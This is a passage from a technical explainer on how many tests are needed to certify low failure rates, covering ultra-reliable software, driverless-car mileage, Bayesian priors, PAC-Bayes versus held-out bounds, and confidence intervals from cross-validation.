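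The betting method described earlier yields such a sequence, and the number of tests it needs for a single target is easy to work out. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the gambler again has to turn $1 into $20. Suppose she stakes 90% of her money on each answer being correct, so that a single failure does not bankrupt her. At fair odds, a correct answer increases her money by 0.9 millionths of its value, and a failure leaves her with a tenth of it.

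She then reaches 20 dollars after 3.33 million tests if there are no failures, 5.89 million if there is one and 8.45 million if there are two. The corresponding fixed plans need 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 million, so being able to stop at any time requires between 11% and 34% more tests. Ray and Thakkar likewise describe the increase in tests for their own method as a small multiplicative factor.

In return, the tester does not have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. A system that fails once in ten million uses is certain to pass eventually, after an average of about 4.5 million tests. For a system that fails once in two million, a 90% stake is too large, and the gambler reaches her goal only about half the time. If she stakes half her money instead, she is certain to reach it, but she needs 6.0 million tests even without a failure and 19.5 million on average.

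### The debate over ultra-reliable software

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, certifying the system at 95% confidence would take three times as long, even if no failure occurred.

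The requirement is so demanding because flight software handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 over ten hours. It may therefore fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. One failure in a million chatbot answers is a far weaker requirement.

Butler and Finelli examined two proposed shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

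The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test also can't establish independence if it is too short to reveal joint failures. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

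Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion but noted that testing can establish more modest targets. He says that 99% confidence in a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands requires 4,600 failure-free demands, and one in 10,000 requires 46,000. Both figures match the table. Engineers ran statistical tests of this kind on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after it received its licence.

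Littlewood also explains why a repair should restart the count. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the tests run before the fix give no evidence of how serious that fault is. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests without a failure since the last change. If the chatbot fails after 2.9 million tests and the model's instructions are then changed, the tester should start counting again from zero.

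In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini put the limit another way. By a simple Bayesian argument, a system that has run without failure for some time has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. If every failure rate was equally likely before the test, then after n clean tests the chance that the next m uses are also free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. A chatbot that has passed three million tests thus has about an even chance of getting through its next three million uses without a failure, and at 100 million uses a day those take about 43 minutes.

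None of these arguments shows that very low failure rates are impossible to achieve. Littlewood notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service, but argues that nobody could have demonstrated this by testing before release. Butler and Finelli allow for an exception. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because real-time software rarely works this way. A chatbot comes closer to this case because its target failure rate applies to each answer and the tester can run many copies at once.

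### How many miles a driverless car must drive

The same calculation reached a wider public through driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, used as its benchmark the 2013 death rate on US roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

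This figure is a minimum because it applies only if the fleet has no deaths. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only about 9% of the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that such a fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it is safer, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

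More frequent outcomes are much easier to test. The failure-free distance falls to 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. A low crash rate is encouraging, but it bounds the death rate only if the tester also knows what share of crashes would be fatal.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. That conclusion depends on the size of the fleet. At the same speed, 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in three months, but 11 billion miles would take them more than ten years. The developer would surely change the software many times over those years, and a certificate applies to only one fixed version.

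### What prior evidence can save

A tester who already has evidence that the system is reliable might need fewer tests. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior distribution, but after a test with no failures, the answer depends heavily on the chosen prior.

Even priors meant to carry no information give different bounds. The uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1, gives about 1.9/n. A tester who uses it needs 1.9 million clean tests instead of 3.0 million to certify a rate of one in a million, despite knowing nothing more about the system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other priors of this family can bring the bound as close to zero as one likes.

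Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects real knowledge. In their example, doctors give a new contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue visible in X-rays) to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with this average and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. With this prior, the 95% bound after the 167 patients is 0.11%.

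The drop from 1.8% to 0.11% depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Before the first patient receives the agent, this prior gives about an 80% chance that the risk is below one in 10,000, which is less than a tenth of the old agent's risk. The two stated beliefs do not require this, because many other distributions have the same average and the same 95% point. A regulator who doubted that the new agent was so much safer would have no reason to accept the lower bound.

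An upper bound is the right number for a certificate, but not for every calculation that needs a failure rate. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. They put the chance that the baby had the disorder at 1.8% when they used the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, and at 5.3% when they used the average of their Bayesian distribution for that rate. The rule of three gave a cautiously high false-positive rate, which made the disorder look less likely.

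Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, asks the assessor for much less than a full prior. Suppose she is willing to say only that, before the test, she is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in ten million. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. It puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in ten million and 10% just above one in a million, where a system that misses the target has the best chance of passing. After n clean tests, the odds that the system meets the target are

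(0.9/0.1) · e^(−n/10⁷) / e^(−n/10⁶) = 9 · e^(0.9n/10⁶).

An assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs 830,000 clean tests to reach a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If she starts at 50%, she needs 3.27 million, more than the ordinary zero-failure plan requires. The saving therefore comes from strong prior confidence, which itself needs evidence. Littlewood doubts that good development practice can provide that evidence. He found little data linking particular practices to reliability in use, and such data would in any case describe the average product, not the one under test.

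### Proving part of the system safe

Proof can replace some of the tests. Littlewood describes a complex main system with a simple backup, such as the hard-wired one at Sizewell B. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to be 99% sure that it is perfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. If the main system's failures are also independent of whether the backup is perfect, the two fail together with a probability of

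P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

A failure rate of one in 10,000 for the main system, multiplied by a 1% doubt about the backup, gives one in a million. A tester can establish the first number at 95% confidence with 30,000 failure-free tests. The second is a judgement, so the result can be no more reliable than the engineers' reasons for being 99% sure of the backup.

Ray and Thakkar divide the inputs instead of the system. Suppose a proof shows that a program cannot fail except on a region of inputs that occurs with probability w. If the program fails on a share p_R of the inputs in that region, its overall failure rate is w · p_R. To keep this below a target τ, the tester needs p_R to be below τ/w. By the rule of three, this takes

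3w/τ

clean tests drawn from the region. For a target of one in a billion, plain testing takes three billion runs. If the unproved region accounts for one input in 1,000, three million are enough, and if it accounts for one in a million, 3,000 are enough. When w is no larger than τ, no tests are needed at all.

The tool DiSE combines a theorem prover with sampling in this way. In one experiment, it took about 520 samples to determine whether the rate of a rare condition was above or below a threshold, even when the true rate was so close to the threshold that plain sampling had not given an answer after 200,000.

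On 126 programs from a public verification competition, the results were less one-sided. DiSE found the exact rate for 59, which sampling alone can't do, but plain sampling gave the narrower interval on 62. These 126 were the manageable part of a collection of 601 programs. The others included 158 with features the tool does not support and 147 that ran past the time limit.

The method also requires a sound prover, and the tester must know the input distribution exactly to calculate w. She needs a way to draw inputs directly from the unproved region. If the region has a probability of one in 10,000 and she has to draw from all inputs and discard those outside it, she will need an average of 10,000 draws for each useful one.

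Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model's answers, but the software around it may be simple enough to prove correct. Suppose the refund chatbot recognises 99% of questions by fixed rules and replies with text that the company's lawyers have approved. If the company can prove that this part never gives a wrong answer, it only has to test the 1% of questions that reach the model. To certify an overall failure rate of one in a million, it then needs about 30,000 tests without a failure on those questions, instead of three million. It must also check the 1% against real traffic, because the number of tests would double if the model's share of the questions rose to 2%.

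## Why do held-out bounds often beat bounds computed from training data?

Developers usually have far more training data than test data, but a test on 10,000 fresh cases often gives a better guarantee than 60,000 training cases, even if the system gets every training case right. A bound computed from the training data has to allow for the fact that training selected the system because it did well on those same cases, and this allowance is often large enough to outweigh the advantage of having more data.

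### The charge for choosing a system

Suppose the company writes 1,000 versions of its chatbot's instructions, tries each on the same 300 questions, and keeps one that answers them all correctly. Suppose also that every version has a true failure rate of 1.5%. Each then has a 1.1% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly, so on average about 11 of the 1,000 will do so by luck. If the company applies the usual formula to the version it kept, it will wrongly claim a failure rate below 1%.

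A held-out bound only has to hold for one system, fixed before the test. Nobody knows in advance which system training will produce, so a training-set bound has to hold for every possible system at once. The simplest training-set bound, the Occam bound, follows from the union bound.

1. Before seeing the data, the developer gives every possible system c a prior weight P(c). The weights add up to at most 1.
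2. Each system gets its own exact binomial bound, with an allowed chance of error of δ·P(c) instead of δ.
3. The allowances add up to at most δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, including the one for the system that learning returns.

If that system makes no errors on N training cases, its failure rate satisfies

p ≤ [ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)] / N.

The term ln(1/P(c)) loosens the bound to account for choosing among versions. With 1,000 equally weighted versions, it is ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the company's bound rises from 1% to 3.2%. To get back to 1%, the company would need 986 questions instead of 299. A held-out test is the special case in which one system has all the weight, so the term is zero. Langford proves that the Occam bound can't be improved without extra information, so a better proof alone won't remove the term.

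File size is a natural basis for weighting learned systems. If a fixed code describes each possible system in L bits, the developer can give it a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Each bit then adds 0.69 to the penalty, so if two systems make the same training errors, the one with the shorter description gets a lower bound.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

The Occam bound fails for a network whose parameters can be any real numbers, because each of the infinitely many parameter settings normally has a weight of zero, which makes the penalty infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by certifying a randomised system. Learning returns a probability distribution Q over settings, typically the trained parameters plus random noise, and the system draws a new setting from Q for every prediction.

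Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, count the PAC-Bayes-kl bound among the tightest known. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every Q at once:

KL(training error‖true error) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

The left side is the relative entropy from the Chernoff bound, applied to the average error rates of the randomised system. On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the divergence of Q from the prior P. It is the average of ln(Q/P) over settings drawn from Q, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If Q puts all its probability on a single system c, the divergence is ln(1/P(c)), the same term as in the Occam bound.

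More noise brings Q closer to the prior and lowers the divergence, but it also makes the network err more often. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount of noise in the weights of an image classifier cut its accuracy to 67%. A simple nearest-neighbour rule, applied to the same noisy network's features, still reached 84%. They suggest that noise-based bounds are loose partly because the network's final layer tolerates so little noise.

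### 10,000 held-out cases against 60,000 training cases

With 10,000 held-out cases and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.030%. For the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to match this with 60,000 training cases and no errors, its right side can be at most 0.0003, so its numerator can be at most 18.0. The term ln(2√60,000/0.05) takes up 9.2 of that, which leaves 8.8 nats for the divergence between the posterior and the prior. That is enough to select one system from about 6,500 with equal prior weight.

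Nobody knows whether the factor 2√N is necessary. Foong and colleagues trace the question back to 2002 and leave it open. Without this factor, the allowance would rise to 15 nats, the same as the Occam bound permits. That is enough for a choice among 3.2 million systems, or for a 21-bit description, which is less than three characters of plain text.

Trained networks need far longer descriptions. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, report how many bits it takes to describe the changes that training made to an existing language model. Their most compressed method needs as few as 80 bits (55 nats), while a standard method needs between 0.8 million and 28 million bits (up to about 19 million nats).

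Published bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, show the effect. The first three columns below follow a list compiled by Göring and colleagues. The last column gives the exact 95% bound for the same error rate on the 10,000 test images, assuming nobody used those images to choose the network.

| Certified system | Test error | Training-set bound | Held-out bound |
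|---|---|---|---|
| Network with noisy weights (2017) | 2.5% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Compressed network (2019) | 1% | 46% | 1.2% |
| Network with few, coarsely rounded parameters (2022) | 1% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Network with noisy weights (2021) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

A bound of 17% from 60,000 cases implies a divergence of thousands of nats if the training error was close to the test error. The 2021 result by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is much closer to the held-out bound. Their tightest bounds rely on priors learned from part of the training data, which is much like holding data out.

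### When there are only 30 cases

A training-set bound should have its best chance of beating a held-out bound when data is scarce. A developer with 60,000 cases can set aside a few thousand for testing, but when there are only 30, every case kept for testing is a serious loss to training. Foong and colleagues compared the two methods in this small-data setting, under conditions that favoured both as far as possible.

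Each task was to sort points on a line into two classes, given 30 or 60 labelled examples. The researchers generated 80,000 such tasks and used them to train separate learning algorithms, each tuned to make one particular bound as low as possible on average. They then compared the bounds at 90% confidence on 1,024 new tasks. They also varied the share of examples used to train the system or, for PAC-Bayes, to learn the prior.

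The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any Chernoff bound on held-out cases, but the exact binomial bound, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, was lower than all of them. With 30 examples, that split leaves 18 for testing, and the choice of formula matters a good deal at this size. If the system errs on one of the 18, the exact bound is 19.9% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%.

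The paper also proves that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can be lower, on average, than the PAC-Bayes-kl formula without its 2√N factor, which helps to explain the result. When learning leaves the prior unchanged, that formula is the Chernoff bound. PAC-Bayes therefore starts from a looser formula than the exact one, even before adding any penalty for learning.

These were artificial tasks with learners built for the purpose, so they show what is possible and not what a developer would get in practice. But according to Foong and colleagues, Langford compared the two kinds of bound on real datasets of about 145 cases, and the held-out bounds were better there too.

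### What holding data out costs

The held-out bound in that experiment was lower, but it certified a worse system. That system's learner was trained on 40% of the examples and had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes learner, which could use them all. A developer whose first priority is the best possible system, with a certificate second, might reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes learner despite its higher bound.

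*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) describes how splitting the data can hurt in medical imaging, where samples are small and one diagnosis may cover several kinds of patient. The training part may contain few or no members of a rare group. In the paper's simulations, an error estimate from the full sample, corrected upwards, could be valid and tighter than one from split data. This advantage disappeared once the sample was large enough.

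How much data does a developer have to hold out before the held-out bound wins? Suppose that the observed error rate is the same either way, and compare a Chernoff bound on n held-out cases with the corresponding Occam bound on all N cases. The training-set bound is lower only if

ln(1/P(c)) < (N/n − 1) · ln(1/δ).

At 95% confidence, a developer who holds out 10% of the data gets a tighter bound from the held-out data than from the training data, unless what was learned can be described in fewer than 39 bits. Holding out 1% is enough if the description takes more than 428 bits. For most learned systems, a small held-out share therefore gives the better bound. Leaving that share out of training makes the system worse, but only slightly when data is plentiful.

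### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior has to be independent of the cases used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other cases. The developer can therefore split the data, learn a prior from the first part, and compute the bound on the second. The final system may still learn from both parts. If the first part already gives a good system, training on the second changes it only a little, so the divergence from the prior is small.

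In the extreme case, the developer learns nothing from the second part, so the divergence is zero and the second part is simply a held-out set. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound then becomes a Chernoff bound with an extra ln(2√N) in the numerator, where N now counts only the cases in the second part. The extra term is there because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound must also hold when the developer does learn from the test cases.

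That permission can weaken the bound considerably. Suppose 30,000 of the 60,000 cases are used to choose the prior and the system makes no errors on the other 30,000. The bound now matches the one from 10,000 error-free held-out cases only if the divergence is at most 0.14 nats, which allows almost no further learning. A developer who stopped learning after the first half could treat the second half as a plain held-out test and claim a failure rate below 0.010%.

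The method is more useful when the alternative is no guarantee at all. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) averaged the parameters of several existing models, learning only the weights in the average. They used 100 labelled images per task. On MNIST, with separate weights for each layer, the merged model had a test error of 11.3%, but its bound was vacuous (no better than 100%). With a prior learned from half of the images, the bound fell to 30.9% and the test error was 11.7%.

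### Certificates for merged models

Kim and colleagues compared this method with a plain split, which used half of the images for learning and the other half for a held-out bound. They found that the training-set bound was usually lower. But they describe the held-out bound as a Chernoff bound, and the exact bound would have been lower than that. If a merge learned from 50 MNIST images failed on 6 of the other 50, the exact bound would be 24.3% even at 97.5% confidence, compared with the 30.9% above.

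The same problem affects the paper's results for Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The paper compares a training-set bound for a merged version, which had learned from 100 examples, with a held-out bound for the original model on the same examples. All 100 count as held-out cases for the original because it had not learned from them. On a test of adjective order, the original made 21 errors. The paper gives a held-out bound of 40.2% for the original and a training-set bound of 35.7% for the merged model.

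But the 40.2% comes from the paper's PAC-Bayes formula with a divergence of zero, so it includes a penalty that a held-out test does not need. The exact bound for 21 errors in 100 is 30.3% at 97.5% confidence, which is lower than the merged model's bound. The order reverses like this on three of the fifteen tasks in the comparison. On the other twelve, merging reduced errors enough that the merged model still has the lower bound.

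The paper's main achievement is still a meaningful guarantee for a large model after learning from only 100 examples. This guarantee is possible because merging learns very few numbers and the bound does not depend on the size of the underlying models.

### Certificates for language-model judges

Lamb and colleagues computed error bounds for judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They adapted five existing judges to four collections of labelled examples. Their most compressed method learns as little as one number per layer of the model and stores it in two bits. The table gives the lowest training-set bound for each collection and the test error of the judge that achieved it. The last column comes from a separate comparison, in which they held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computed a Chernoff bound from the held-out part.

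| Collection | Training examples | Training-set bound | Test error | Share held out when the held-out bound became lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | about 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8% | 15.8% | about 10% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | about 1% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | bounds within 3 points of each other |

When very few cases were held out, the training-set bound was lower by as much as 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the training-set bound helps most on small collections, where getting a competitive held-out bound means holding out a substantial share of the data. But 10% of Egida is only 79 examples, and 1% of Aegis is about 290. Anyone who can label that many more answers can hold them out and get the lower of the two bounds, while still training on all the original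 data.

Getting a low training-set bound also reduces accuracy, because the bound is low only for judges with very short descriptions. On Egida, the largest Qwen3Guard judge had a test error of 9.7% with standard fine-tuning, compared with 15.8% for the compressed version. The training-set bound for standard fine-tuning was vacuous for every model and collection, including BeaverTails with its 300,000 examples.

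A held-out bound does not depend on how briefly the judge can be described. If the standard judge, trained on the other 713 Egida examples, erred on 8 of the 79 held-out ones, its exact 95% bound would be 17.6%. That is less than half the bound for the compressed judge, which is also less accurate.

### Guiding and explaining learning

A training-set bound can be useful where a held-out bound is not, because it contains the training error and a measure of complexity, both of which a learning algorithm can compute and reduce. Langford notes that such bounds can directly motivate new algorithms. Kim and colleagues tried using the bound itself as the learning objective. For the MNIST merge with separate weights for each layer, the bound fell from vacuous to 53.2%, but the test error rose from 11.3% to 34.3%. For merges with fewer weights, the test error hardly changed.

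A training-set bound can also help a developer choose between finished systems when there is no data to spare for a held-out set. Lamb and colleagues selected settings for one judge either by the lowest training-set bound or by the lowest error on a held-out 10% of the data. The average test errors were close, at 21.7% using the bound and 20.9% using the held-out data.

A held-out bound can't help anyone understand why learning worked, because it depends only on the number of cases and errors. Lamb and colleagues point out that it gives the same guarantee to a judge described in a thousand bits and one described in a million, if both make the same number of held-out errors. The Occam bound, by contrast, helps explain overfitting. The more systems a learner can choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the training data by luck.

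For modern networks this explanation is incomplete. In the judge experiments, shorter descriptions almost always came with lower bounds, as expected, because the formula includes the description length. But the actual errors mostly rose as the descriptions got shorter. On BeaverTails, the judges with the longest descriptions had test errors of about 14%, while the most compressed ones had between 16% and 21%. Long descriptions made those judges hard to certify from their training data without making them fail more often on new cases.

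## Can cross-validation replace a separate test set?

Developers often use cross-validation when they have too little data to spare a separate test set. They train several models and test each one on the cases left out of its training, so that every labelled case is used for both training and testing. This gives a useful estimate of how well a learning procedure works, but it can't certify the final model, because it doesn't test that model.

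Suppose the company has 3,000 labelled customer messages and wants a program that recognises refund requests. Ten-fold cross-validation works as follows.

1. Shuffle the messages and divide them into ten groups of 300, called folds.
2. Train a model on nine of the folds (2,700 messages) and count its errors on the tenth.
3. Repeat this with a new model for each fold, until every message has served once as a test case.
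4. Divide the total number of errors by 3,000 to get the cross-validation estimate.
5. Train the final model on all 3,000 messages with the same procedure.

Each of the ten tests is an ordinary held-out test of one model. The difficulty comes from pooling their results and applying them to an eleventh model.

### Which error rate does it estimate?

The pooled result could be an estimate of any of three quantities. The error of the final model is the failure rate of the program the company deploys, which is what a certificate has to bound. The average error of the fold models is the mean of ten failure rates, one for each model trained on 2,700 messages. The expected error of the learning procedure is the average failure rate of the models it would produce from fresh sets of 3,000 messages.

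The expected error of a training procedure can differ greatly from the error of the final model. Suppose that, because of randomness in training, one run in 20 produces a model that fails on 10% of messages, while the other runs produce models that never fail. The procedure's expected error is 0.5%, but the final model's error is either zero or 10%. The ten models trained in cross-validation have an average error of zero about 60% of the time, and at least 1% otherwise.

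In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) studied which of these rates the estimate tracks. Their main theorem covers ordinary least squares, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to a numerical outcome, when the outcomes follow such a sum plus normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, the cross-validation estimate for a given set of inputs is statistically independent of the final model's true error.

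The proof relies on the fact that, in this setting, the final model's fitted weights are independent of its residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. The model's true error depends only on the weights. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, because adding any weighted sum of the inputs to the outcomes shifts every model's predictions by as much as the outcomes and leaves the errors unchanged. Cross-validating on new outcomes for the same inputs would therefore be just as informative about the original model.

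The estimate is therefore closer, on average, to the procedure's expected error than to the final model's error. Bates and colleagues proved this only for least squares. In their simulations of logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no outcomes, the estimate did track the final model's error, but weakly. The distinction also matters less when the dataset is large relative to the number of quantities being learned, because different training sets then produce nearly the same model.

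The estimate also tends to be slightly too high, because each fold model is trained on only 90% of the data. In one simulation with 200 cases, the average estimate was 26.7% and the true expected error was 25.6%. Overestimating the error is safe, but the size of the gap depends on how quickly the procedure improves with more data.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

The usual standard error treats the 3,000 results as independent. Two messages in the same fold are tested on the same model, so if that model is unusually poor, both are more likely to produce errors. Messages in different folds are tested on different models, but any two of these models share 2,400 of their 2,700 training messages. Each message also helps to train the models tested on the other nine folds.

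Even a very weak correlation matters when there are this many pairs. If every pair of results had a correlation of only 0.001, the variance of the pooled error rate would be four times the usual figure, and the standard error twice as large.

Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 cases and 1,000 input variables, of which only four affect the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The true variance was about 2.65 times the estimate, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

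A better formula can't fully solve the problem. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator computed from a single run of cross-validation is unbiased for the variance under every data distribution. Let μ be the average error, n the number of cases and m the number in each fold. By symmetry, only three quantities determine the variance of the estimate: the variance a of one result, the covariance b of two results in the same fold, and the covariance c of two results in different folds. Adding up all the pairs gives

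variance of the estimate = (1/n)·a + ((m − 1)/n)·b + ((n − m)/n)·c.

To estimate a variance, we have to combine squares and products of the observed results. A squared result averages a + μ², a product of two results from the same fold averages b + μ², and a product of two results from different folds averages c + μ². To get a, b and c in the right proportions, the three kinds of term need total weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. The μ² would cancel only if these weights added up to zero, but they add up to 1, so the combination averages the desired variance plus μ².

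Subtracting the square of the observed error rate does not help, because that square averages μ² plus the variance we want to find. From one run, we can measure how much the results vary around their own average, but not how far that average would move with a new dataset.

### How often the intervals miss

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the problem on 2,047 public datasets with yes/no outcomes. The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For each dataset, Roth withheld half the rows to estimate the true score and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest. The usual 95% interval is the mean of the five fold scores plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √5.

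These intervals contained the withheld half's score only 55% of the time, averaged over logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. Replacing 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution, which allows for having only five scores, raised the figure to 70%. Each algorithm gave usable results on between 1,774 and 1,850 datasets. Coverage was about the same for datasets with fewer than 200 rows as for those with more than 5,000.

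Correlated folds are only part of the explanation, because the score on the withheld half is itself a noisy measurement of the true score. If the five folds were independent and the withheld half were as noisy as the cross-validation estimate, the two kinds of interval would contain the withheld score about 76% and 88% of the time. The observed figures are still nearly 20 percentage points below these.

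Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, avoided most of this noise by measuring the true error on 100,000 separate cases. They compared 13 interval methods on 19 prediction problems, 18 of them simulated. They trained on 100 to 10,000 cases and usually repeated each experiment 500 times. They rejected methods whose 95% intervals covered the true error less than 85% of the time on average, or whose typical width was more than about twice the ideal. Five methods remained after further checks.

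One of the five was a plain holdout that trained on 90% of the cases and tested on the other 10%. Its coverage was about 4 percentage points below the nominal 95%, but its intervals were considerably wider than those of the best resampling methods. It was reliable because it tests only one model, so it has no correlations between folds.

The main results leave out three problems on which every method did badly. All three had numerical outcomes, with features such as extreme outliers that make the average loss hard to estimate. A count of yes/no failures can't contain such outliers, though rare failures create other difficulties.

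### Repairs that use more training runs

Bates and colleagues introduced nested cross-validation, which measures how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the true error rate.

1. Set one fold aside and run nine-fold cross-validation on the other nine. Call the estimated error A.
2. Train one model on all nine folds and test it on the fold set aside. Call the observed error B.
3. Compute (A − B)², and subtract the ordinary estimate of B's sampling variance.
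4. Repeat for every fold and many random reshuffles, and average the results.

The squared gap reflects both the error of the cross-validation estimate and the sampling error in B. The sampling error is easy to estimate because B comes from an ordinary held-out test. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of cross-validation's mean squared error for a model trained on nine folds. A small adjustment converts this estimate to the full sample size. This approach does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's result, which covers a single run.

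In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 input variables, 90% intervals from ordinary cross-validation missed the final model's error 28% of the time, and those from nested cross-validation missed it 13% of the time. With 200 cases, the miss rates were 21% and 8%. The nested intervals were 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary ones. But there is no proof that they reach the stated coverage, and the 200 reshuffles in these experiments required 20,000 training runs per dataset.

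A cheaper repair comes from Nadeau and Bengio. The developer repeatedly splits the data at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and computes the variance s² of the resulting test errors. If the splits were independent, the squared standard error after 25 of them would be s²/25. The corrected formula is

s² · (1/25 + 1/9),

where 1/9 is the ratio of test cases to training cases. This makes the standard error about 1.9 times as large. More splits shrink the first term but not the second, which reflects the fact that reshuffling the same data doesn't produce new data.

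The correction is an unproven rule of thumb, but it did well in the benchmark. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend it, with at least 25 splits, for datasets of more than about 100 cases. For smaller datasets, their recommendations include nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 reshuffles, which takes at least 625 training runs. Either method is practical for a small classifier but hardly for a large language model.

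### What stability makes possible

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that the usual interval can be correct if its target is the average error of the fold models and if the learning procedure is stable. Under these conditions, the gap between the cross-validation estimate and this target behaves like an average of independent terms, one for each case. By the central limit theorem, the gap then follows a bell curve when there are enough cases.

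Stability here means how much the model's loss on a new case changes when one training case is replaced, minus the change in the model's average loss. This subtraction is needed because the target already includes each fold model's average. The mean square of the difference must shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² measures how much the expected loss varies from case to case. Many procedures satisfy a condition of this kind, including nearest-neighbour methods and some forms of the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

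For yes/no failures, the resulting standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed error rate. This is nearly the same formula that failed badly on 90 cases with 1,000 variables. Bayle and colleagues tested it with ten folds on 700 to 11,000 cases from particle physics and flight records, using strongly regularised networks, shallow random forests and other stable learners. The 95% intervals covered the average error of the fold models close to 95% of the time.

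The cross-validation intervals did not always cover the error of the final model. In the benchmark, when the learner was still improving with more data, they covered that error less often as the datasets grew, because the intervals became narrower while the fold models were still slightly worse than the final one. Coverage of the fold models' average error stayed stable.

Low failure rates make the stability condition harder to meet. At a failure rate of 0.1%, σ² is at most about 0.001, compared with up to 0.25 when failures are common. A procedure must therefore be much less sensitive to individual training cases for the theorem to apply. The theorem also holds only in the limit of large samples, so it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for any particular n.

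### Comparing two procedures

A developer may only want to know which of two learning procedures is better. Cross-validation runs both on the same folds, so much of the noise cancels. This seems to make it well suited to the comparison, but it also makes σ² small for the difference between their losses, so even slight instability can matter.

Bayle and colleagues saw this happen when they weakened the regularisation of their neural network and deepened the trees of their random forest. Intervals for each procedure's error remained good, but every test of which procedure was better, except the one based on a single holdout, gave false positives more than 5% of the time.

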